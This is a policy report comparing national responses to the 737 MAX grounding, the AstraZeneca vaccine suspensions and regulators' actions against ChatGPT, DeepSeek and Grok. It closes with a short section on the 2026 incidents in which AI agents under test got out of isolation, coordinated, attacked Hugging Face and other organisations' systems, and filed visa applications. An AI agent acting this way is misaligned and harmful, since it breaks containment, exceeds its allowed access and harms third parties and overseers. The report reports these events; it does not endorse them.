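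Trust is especially hard to interpret because it can replace rules. Besley and Dann (2023), in *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key*, argue that European governments' ability to respond depended on trust and voluntary compliance. A government has less need to issue orders if people follow its advice, and Swedish officials defended their approach on these grounds. But New Zealanders also trust their government and one another more than most people do, and their government chose one of the world's strictest lockdowns. High trust made both policies workable but did not determine which one a country chose. *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis* adds that trust was closely linked to wealth and health spending, so its separate effect is uncertain.

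Democracies were slower to adopt containment policies at first. In Sebhatu and colleagues' model, each extra point on a 100-point democracy index lowered the rate of adoption by 6%. A ten-point difference would roughly halve it, though the confidence interval nearly includes no effect. More democratic countries were also more sensitive to what their neighbours did. The delay may have been short. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites a study by Chiplunkar and Das in which non-democracies had stricter rules before their first case, but democracies caught up within a week of their own first case.

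China and New Zealand both pursued elimination, so regime type did not determine a country's strategy, but it may have affected how long the strategy lasted. China's leaders faced no opposition party or free press that could push them to change course, and they kept the policy long after New Zealand had begun to abandon it.

Party politics had no consistent effect across countries. Sweden's Social Democrats and New Zealand's Labour Party are both centre-left, but the governments they led adopted opposite policies. In the United States, Republican governors were generally slower than Democrats to issue stay-at-home orders. In Europe, however, Toshkov and colleagues found that right-wing and authoritarian-leaning governments acted faster. Several of those governments were in poorer eastern countries with lower trust, and the researchers usually tested one characteristic at a time, so they may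 have measured the effect of region rather than party. *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis* found no significant link between responses and parties' authoritarian leanings.

In Toshkov and colleagues' study, decentralised countries also acted later, while coalitions and second chambers made no clear difference. Veto players can slow a law, but they matter less when ministers act under emergency powers. Federalism mattered more in the United States because the states held the power to order lockdowns. But federations can still adopt strict policies. In Australia, also a federation, the states helped keep infections very low by closing their borders to one another.

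### Earlier epidemics and geography

South Korea's experience of MERS led to the law that its contact tracers used. Broader claims about the effect of earlier epidemics are harder to test. Sebhatu and colleagues considered the effect of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, but Canada was the only OECD country that had recorded more than 100 cases. Taiwan had a serious SARS outbreak and kept COVID-19 out for more than a year. Canada did not keep it out, and New Zealand did without having had a SARS epidemic.

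Geography explains New Zealand's choice better. Its distance from other countries gave it several weeks to watch Europe's outbreak, and it could close its border without stopping lorries or daily commuters. Australia and Taiwan are islands too, and South Korea's only land border is shut. China succeeded in 2020 and 2021 without being an island, but few governments could seal off whole cities so often. Britain and Ireland are also islands, yet neither attempted New Zealand's strategy in 2020. By the time they imposed lockdowns in March, the virus was spreading widely in both countries, and keeping it out would have required closing the border between Ireland and Northern Ireland or adopting the same policy on both sides.

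Some researchers doubt that politics explains much of the early response. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, note that in earlier studies, theories from political science explained very little about how European democracies reacted to the first wave. Imitation is one likely reason, because governments that all copy their neighbours within two weeks will act alike even if their parties, institutions and levels of trust differ.

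## Two products suspended across borders: the Boeing 737 MAX and the AstraZeneca vaccine

A regulator can suspend an aircraft model or a vaccine within hours, without a new law. In March 2019 nearly every country that used the Boeing 737 MAX grounded it within four days. Two years later more than a dozen European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, while Britain and others kept using it. In both cases, countries disagreed about when and how to bring the product back.

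### Two crashes and the software behind them

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346.

Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS corrected this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

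After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, told pilots how to respond to such a fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The public learned of the estimate a year later.

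### From China to the United States in two days

On 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, China grounded its 737 MAX fleet, about a quarter of those Boeing had delivered. FlightGlobal notes that others could still attribute the decision to politics because China and the United States were in a trade dispute. Indonesia followed nine hours later. That same day, Thailand had no plans to ground the aircraft (Fortune, 2019), and the FAA told foreign regulators that it was still airworthy.

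On 12 March, countries including Singapore, Australia, Britain, Germany and France stopped MAX flights. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019) cited the "unprecedented loss" of two such aircraft in recent months. Four hours after the Irish ban began, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, grounded the MAX across Europe as "a precautionary measure". Its order also covered foreign airlines, and two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back.

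Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said on 12 March that he would fly on a MAX himself. The next day he banned it because satellite data suggested similarities between the crashes. He said the data were not conclusive but "that threshold has been crossed", according to GeekWire. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that about 40 countries had already barred the aircraft.

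The FAA grounded the MAX hours after Canada did. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited the satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage, which pointed to a possible shared cause. By 18 March airlines had grounded every MAX in the world.

Until then the FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the aircraft was unsafe. But two crashes so close together were already evidence. The fleet was making about 8,600 flights a week when it was grounded. Even at that rate ever since the MAX entered service in May 2017, it would have made only about 800,000 flights. Large passenger jets had roughly one fatal accident per 3 million flights in 2018, so an ordinary aircraft would be expected to have about 0.27 fatal accidents in that time. The probability of two or more is

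1 − *e*^(−0.27) × (1 + 0.27) ≈ 0.03

The fleet had in fact made fewer flights, so the probability was even lower. This was a good reason to suspect a design fault but not proof of one, because with many aircraft models in service, one may have unusually many accidents by chance.

### Why regulators usually defer

A provider state is the country with legal power over the company that supplies a technology. For the MAX, this was the United States, and the countries whose airlines flew the plane were user states. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet minimum international standards. The provider state examines the design and warns the others of safety problems. User states may do their own checks, but few have the engineers or test data to repeat the whole certification, and manufacturers would face heavy costs if every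 country did.

Countries outside the United States control their own airlines and airspace, so they did not need the FAA's permission to ground the MAX. They had deferred to the FAA because they trusted its judgement. Dozens of them grounded the plane before the FAA did, which showed that its assurance was no longer enough for them.

Foreign regulators demanded less evidence than the FAA before grounding the 737 MAX, though they knew no more about what had gone wrong. EASA had no direct access to the Ethiopian investigation and gave this as one of its reasons for caution. Later inquiries supported the regulators' distrust of the FAA, finding that it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and had not fully understood how MCAS worked.

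### The MAX returns to service

| Jurisdiction | Grounded | Allowed to return | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| China | 11 March 2019 | First passenger flight on 13 January 2023 | 46 months |

These four jurisdictions grounded the MAX within two days of one another, but the last allowed it to return to service more than two years after the first. The FAA acted first this time. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required repairs to each aircraft, new pilot training and maintenance work before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The revised MCAS compared readings from two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly.

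This time EASA reviewed the flight controls itself rather than simply accepting the FAA's decision, and it added conditions. For example, it allowed pilots to disable a false stall warning that shakes the control column, and at first it barred airlines from using the MAX for certain high-precision landings. Canada also set its own conditions.

China's regulator listed the changes it required to the 737 MAX in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the plane for another 13 months. Safety alone probably does not explain the delay, since China's COVID-19 restrictions had reduced demand for flights and its relations with the United States were poor.

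### Clotting reports split Europe

In early March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine after a nurse died of a clotting disorder, and several other countries suspended it too. On 11 March Denmark became the first country to stop using the vaccine altogether, according to Daily Sabah. Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Thailand and Congo soon followed (OPB, 2021), and then Ireland and the Netherlands.

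Germany suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 15 March, and France, Italy and Spain did so the same day. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines regulator, called Italy's suspension a political choice, made because other countries, including Germany and France, had stopped using the vaccine. Governments had similarly copied one another's lockdowns a year earlier.

*Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU members that had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine by 16 March, but the list includes Austria and Romania, which had stopped only particular batches. Britain, Belgium, Poland and Greece kept using it. Hungary also kept using it, and was the only one of the eight countries covered in *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* that never suspended it.

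Officials could disagree partly because they were counting different sets of cases. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which authorises medicines for the EU, had received 30 reports of clots among about 5 million vaccinated people by 10 March. The EMA said this was no higher than the rate in the general population, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. But the alarming cases were a rare kind, in which clots formed in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, while the blood was short of platelets, the cells that help it clot. Germany had seven cases of clots in those veins among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when about one would have been expected.

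Later figures show why the length of the comparison period matters. Brazete, Aguiar and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines*, cite 169 such brain clots among 34 million vaccinations and a normal rate of 15 per million people a year. They compare the reports with the number expected over four months, which is 5 per million, or 170 cases. They conclude that there was an excess, but this comparison shows none. Their conclusion was still right, because the clotting cases they reviewed appeared within 26 days of vaccination, and the normal rate would produce only about 36 cases in that time.

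On 18 March the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. According to AFMPS, the Belgian medicines agency, the EMA had by then reviewed 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins and seven of clots in many blood vessels at once, among about 20 million people vaccinated in Britain and the European Economic Area. A link was possible but not proven. In April the EMA listed the unusual clots as a very rare side effect, and its *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* put the risk at about 1 in 100,000.

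The EMA decides whether a vaccine may be sold in the EU, but each government decides who should get it. Countries that had paused the vaccine therefore had to make their own decisions after the March finding, according to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals.

| Country | March 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Suspended on 11 March | Dropped from the national programme in April |
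| Norway | Suspended on 11 March | Dropped from the national programme in May |
| Germany | Suspended on 15 March | Resumed on 19 March, mainly for people 60 and over from the end of the month |
| France | Suspended on 15 March | Resumed on 19 March for people 55 and over |
| Italy | Suspended on 15 March | Resumed on 19 March, recommended for people 60 and over from April |
| Sweden | Suspended on 16 March | Resumed on 25 March for people 65 and over, ended in July |
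| United Kingdom | Continued | Alternative offered to under-30s from April and under-40s from May |

Several of these limits reversed earlier ones. Ten European countries had restricted the vaccine's use in people over 65 because the trials provided too little data on them, according to *‘Erring on the side of rare events’*. Sweden, for example, first gave it only to people under 65 and later only to people 65 and over.

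### Risk and benefit by age

Cambridge University's Winton Centre, in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), compared how many clotting cases the vaccine would cause with how many intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. The figures below are per 100,000 people and assume that 2 in every 10,000 people become infected each day, roughly the British level in March 2021.

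The last column is calculated from those figures. If the vaccine causes *H* serious harms and prevents *B* admissions in 16 weeks, waiting for an equally effective vaccine without the clotting risk is worthwhile only if it takes less than 16 × *H* / *B* weeks.

| Age | Admissions prevented | Serious clots caused | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22 weeks |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 5 weeks |
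| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 10 days |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 4 days |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 2 days |

For people in their twenties, the expected harm was slightly greater than the benefit. For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for each serious clot. The balance also depended on the infection rate. At three times the rate, the vaccine prevented 2.2 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, twice the number of clots, according to the Winton Centre.

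These figures count an intensive-care admission and a serious clot as equally bad, which is debatable because 44 per cent of the patients with clots in Brazete and colleagues' review died. They also omit milder illness, long COVID and the protection of other people, all of which would favour vaccination. The benefit continues after 16 weeks, while the clotting risk comes only with the injection.

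The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* reports that lower infection rates in Britain help explain why it set an age limit when the EMA did not. Infection rates can't explain France's much higher limit, because in early April France had roughly ten times as many recorded infections per person as Britain, which should have made the vaccine worth using at younger ages. Similarly, *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* found that in Italy the benefits clearly outweighed the risks for everyone over 30, yet Italy recommended the vaccine only for people over 60.

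*‘Erring on the side of rare events’* offers a psychological explanation, which is that regulators gave too much weight to rare harms. But high minimum ages could also make sense for a country that had several vaccines. It could give AstraZeneca doses to older people and save its other vaccines for younger people, without making anyone wait longer, as long as enough older people still needed a first dose.

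The same point restricts what later research can show about the age limits. In *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025) estimated that the vaccine prevented 14,234 deaths in the European Economic Area by the end of 2021, against 503 reported cases of the clotting disorder by July 2021. They found that benefits outweighed risks at every age. However, they assumed that the use of other vaccines would have stayed the same without it, so they did not test whether younger people would have been better off with a different vaccine.

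### Why regulators agreed on the MAX but not on the vaccine

The most important difference was how much harm a delay could do. Grounding the MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion and disrupted many airlines, but passengers could take other aircraft, and a week's delay put few lives at risk, so even a modest suspicion of a shared fault justified the grounding. Suspending a vaccine during an epidemic leaves people exposed to the disease and can also damage confidence. In a YouGov poll taken during the suspensions, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe, though the clotting reports alone may have had that effect.

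The possible cause was easier to see with the MAX. By March 2019 two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off, and investigators of the Lion Air crash had already drawn attention to the MCAS software, though nobody had yet proved that it caused the Ethiopian crash. A link between the vaccine and clots was harder to see because clots are common in unvaccinated people. Countries also had different evidence about the vaccine from their own populations. By 18 March Britain had found five cases of brain clots among 11 million people given the AstraZeneca vaccine. Britain had vaccinated the oldest people first, while Germany had initially reserved the vaccine for people under 65, who turned out to face a higher risk of these clots.

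Regulators influenced one another in both cases, but a foreign ban had more practical force in aviation. Once Europe closed its airspace to the MAX, airlines elsewhere could not fly it there even if their own regulators still considered it safe. The FAA, the last major regulator defending the aircraft, then grounded it too. By contrast, Denmark's decision to stop using the vaccine did not prevent anyone in Britain from getting it.

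The United States was slow to restrict an American aircraft, and Britain kept using a vaccine developed at Oxford. National loyalty may have played a part in both countries, but it does not explain why Belgium and Hungary also kept using the vaccine. Britain also had good medical reasons to continue, since it had built much of its vaccination campaign on AstraZeneca and could not have replaced the doses quickly.

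When Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine in April, its health authority said that the epidemic was under control, that most of the people at highest risk had already been vaccinated and that other vaccines were available. Poorer countries had fewer alternatives. According to Brazete and colleagues, AstraZeneca's vaccine cost $2.15 to $5.25 a dose and could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, while Pfizer's cost $14.70 to $19.90 and needed storage at −60°C or below. Congo had received 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses when it postponed its campaign in March. It began vaccinating on 19 April, but soon had to give 1.3 million of those doses to other African countries because it could not use them before they expired.

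## National responses to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Since 2023, governments have restricted three AI chatbots because of the personal data they used or the images they produced. ChatGPT comes from the American company OpenAI, DeepSeek from a Chinese company of the same name, and Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. These episodes did far less harm than a nuclear accident or an air crash, but each chatbot spread to dozens of countries within weeks. Many governments therefore faced the same problem at once, and most of them applied laws that predated the chatbot.

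### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, a bug showed some of its users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the Garante's four findings:

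- OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the case, traces the inquiry to press reports about the bug. None of the four findings concerned the bug, and the Garante could have made them at any time since the launch, so the bug was a focusing event for existing problems.

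The Garante's president could issue the order without anyone else's prior agreement. He did so under an urgent procedure, and his colleagues ratified the order on 8 April. The authority had already ordered TikTok to stop processing some users' data in 2021, after a ten-year-old girl died in Palermo, and had taken similar action against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023.

OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, because it could not run the service there without processing Italians' data. The Garante did not tell internet providers to block it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

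OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, and OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training and let people object. It also had to correct false information about people or, where that was technically impossible, delete their data. To train on users' conversations, it had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest" rather than its contract with them. New and existing users had to state their age. The remaining two measures, a plan for checking ages properly and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines.

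These demands were modest, given that the Garante had questioned the legal basis for training the model. None required OpenAI to retrain it. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

The order also affected users outside Italy. The Garante had asked for tools that worked at least for people in Italy, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI let all European users keep their conversations out of its training data.

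### Other authorities and the same chatbot

OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU in spring 2023, so every national authority could apply the GDPR to it independently. Europe is an unusually good comparison because both the law and the product were the same. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists investigations by Spain, Poland, France and several German states, but only Italy's authority stopped ChatGPT.

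The law allowed authorities to use emergency powers but did not require them to, and the Garante was more willing than most. European governments had followed one another in suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine, but a privacy regulator that waited was much less likely to be blamed for a death. The authorities could also show that they were acting by pointing to the joint taskforce they set up in April 2023 through their joint body, the European Data Protection Board. The taskforce published preliminary findings 13 months later in the board's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

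Governments outside the EU responded more mildly. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023 after a complaint, and three provincial commissioners joined it in May, but Canadians could keep using ChatGPT. Altman visited Tokyo on 10 April, while Italians had no access to ChatGPT, and discussed opening an office there with the prime minister. Japan's privacy commission warned OpenAI in June not to collect sensitive data without consent. The March bug had exposed the data of 687 South Koreans, and in July South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of learning of it.

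### The Italian fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Its reasons included the training data, the lack of age checks, and OpenAI's failure to report the bug to the Garante or carry out the campaign required in 2023.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the same court annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

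The case depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, under which the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU base normally leads on cases that affect several member states. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought formal charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the parts of the case about continuing violations. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision.

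PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stresses that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The accusation in its title is harder to support, because OpenAI told the court that it had set up the Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's first order, so it cannot have been responding to that order. But the ruling allows a company to move a case to another country by establishing a base there before the decision.

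The court noted that the GDPR still allows any national authority to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Another four-week suspension might therefore be lawful, even though the fine was not.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. The temporary order therefore changed more than the fine did. The Forum overstates the change when it credits the order with bringing in an "age verification system". In April 2023 OpenAI was only asking users to confirm their age, and The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reports that the Garante was still pressing it for real verification.

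### Italian programmers during the block

The sudden loss of ChatGPT let economists study how much people had come to depend on it. In April 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They estimated

*effect* = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

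which removes anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

A release is a version of a program that is ready for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, about half the average of 2.4 per cent. There was no significant effect over the next three working days. The estimate was very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly a 9 per cent fall to a 91 per cent fall. Neither broader measures of output nor users without an affiliation showed a significant change.

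Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper that reported the 50 per cent fall with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of over 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days. They found no significant overall effect on output, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a reported bug. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down.

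A longer study found the opposite for beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Productivity fell by 6.4 per cent when Italians lost ChatGPT, and it fell most among the least experienced programmers. Four days is a short time to judge software development, but a longer period also takes in more events unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the public holiday on 25 April, which Italy and Portugal observe but France does not.

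Many Italians looked for a way round the block. Both versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study examined searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than it would otherwise have been. Use of Tor bridges, which hide internet traffic and are harder to detect, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Neither figure measures how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the order did not affect.

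All these results cover the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Programmers now rely on AI for much more of their work, so the small effects are a poor guide to what a similar block would do today.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American app store. The Garante (2026) recalls millions of downloads in a few days. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. On 29 January the security company Wiz reported that it had found one of DeepSeek's databases, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet.

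The Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, and the ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its answers might be false, which implies that some people in Italy could still use it despite the ban.

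South Korea reached an agreement with DeepSeek, which admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law and appointed a local representative. On 15 February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on the advice of the privacy commission, but existing users could keep using the app and the website remained available. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

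The supplier's behaviour seems to explain much of the difference in how long suspensions lasted. Italy used the same power against OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI negotiated, and its suspension lasted four weeks. DeepSeek at first denied that the law applied, and its suspension lasted more than a year. In South Korea, where DeepSeek co-operated, its app was back in ten weeks.

Australia and Taiwan treated DeepSeek as a security risk but restricted only official use. On 31 January, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use it. On 4 February, Australia's home affairs department ordered federal agencies to remove it from their devices. Australia had already banned TikTok from official devices in 2023, and Taiwan had long restricted Chinese technology in government.

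In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its apps or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data to China. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the apps to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to consider her report but did not have to remove the apps.

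None of these measures could remove the model itself. R1 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and DeepSeek cannot take those copies back. The full model's 671 billion parameters fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it takes a powerful server. But DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, fits in about 3 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. By the end of January, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 through their own cloud services.

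Privacy regulators had little reason to worry about people running their own copies of R1. Italy's Garante was trying to stop data from going to China, and a copy on an Italian company's own server sends nothing there. Such copies would be a serious problem for a government that objected to what the model could do, because users could switch to ones beyond the government's reach.

### Grok

In late December 2025 xAI made it easy for users of X, Musk's social network, to edit photographs by posting a request to Grok. Users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not determine how many showed real people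 who had not consented.

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed on 15 January. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to X and xAI, and judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. All three governments could order internet providers to block a service without waiting for a long investigation. Indonesia had often used this power, for example to block TikTok for about a week in 2018.

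The blocks were short and incomplete. Grok's account still replied to users in Malaysia on X, where much of the abuse had taken place. The Philippines restored access after about a week, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company had promised safeguards.

Britain and the EU investigated instead. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service, but normally only after an investigation. Ofcom said it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app, because the act did not cover every kind of chatbot. The European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA on 26 January, and Ireland's data-protection authority began a GDPR inquiry on 17 February.

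Ireland's authority had already gone to court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reports that X agreed to a permanent halt. The Garante says it had been investigating deepfakes since 2025, but it did not block Grok. X has its EU base in Ireland, which probably made the Garante less willing to act alone than it had been with OpenAI or DeepSeek. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Garante's emergency powers still applied.

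The United States, where Grok's developer, xAI, is based, did not suspend Grok. On 12 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would start using it. The next day the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them, and on 14 January California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI. A 2025 federal law already made it a crime to publish such images, but it mainly targeted the people who posted them.

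X made its main changes within a week of the first block. On 9 January it limited image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers, which critics said turned the abuse into a paid service. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothes, and that this applied worldwide. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get sexualised images of people who had not consented.

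It is hard to say which government's actions led to these changes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok before the announcement of 14 January, but Britain had also opened its investigation by then, and California opened one the same day. The Philippines blocked Grok too late to have influenced the announcement.

### Who could act first

The first authority to act was usually one that already had a quick power suited to the complaint. Italy's Garante could provisionally stop the use of personal data, so it acted first on ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Indonesia and Malaysia could block websites for indecent content, so they acted first on Grok. Australia and Taiwan had rules for keeping risky technology out of government, so they could restrict government use of DeepSeek within days, but they left the public free to use it. Britain and the EU could impose potentially much larger penalties on X,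 but had to investigate first.

These powers do not fully explain the decisions, since most EU authorities had the same powers as the Garante and did not use them. They also suit some failures better than others. A privacy order, for example, has little obvious use against AI agents that break into other organisations' computers, as some did later in 2026.

| Place and chatbot | Trigger | Legal power | Action | Duration | Effect outside the country |
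|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Data leak in March 2023 | GDPR | Order to stop using Italians' data | Four weeks | Training opt-out for all European users |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Doubts about data sent to China | GDPR | Order to stop using Italians' data | Still in force in March 2026 | None on downloaded copies |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Data sent abroad | Privacy law | New downloads suspended by agreement | Ten weeks | Little |
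| Australia, DeepSeek | Security risk | Government security rules | Ban on federal devices | No end date | Little |
| Taiwan, DeepSeek | Security risk | Government security rules | Ban in agencies and critical infrastructure | No end date | Little |
| Germany, DeepSeek | Data sent to China | GDPR and DSA | Report to Apple and Google | No binding ban | Little |
| Indonesia, Grok | Sexualised images | Online content rules | Block | Three weeks | Possible pressure for X's worldwide change |
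| Malaysia, Grok | Sexualised images | Communications law | Block | 12 days | Possible pressure for X's worldwide change |
| Philippines, Grok | Sexualised images | Cybercrime and child-protection laws | Block | About a week | None on X's earlier change |
| United Kingdom, Grok | Sexualised images | Online Safety Act | Investigation of X | Opened 12 January 2026 | Possible pressure for X's worldwide change |
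| European Union, Grok | Sexualised images | DSA and GDPR | Investigations of X | Opened January and February 2026 | None on X's earlier change |
| California, Grok | Sexualised images | State law | Investigation of xAI | Opened 14 January 2026 | Unclear, began the day X announced its change |

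## National responses to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by itself, for example by running code or using websites, instead of only answering questions. By early December, no government was known to have suspended the use of a model because of these incidents.

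### Tests that reached outside systems

In the best-known incident, in July, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a week, according to the Ukrainian news site Inshe.tv. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

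Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, and says that agents attacked European, Australian and American websites. One of the Australian sites was a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

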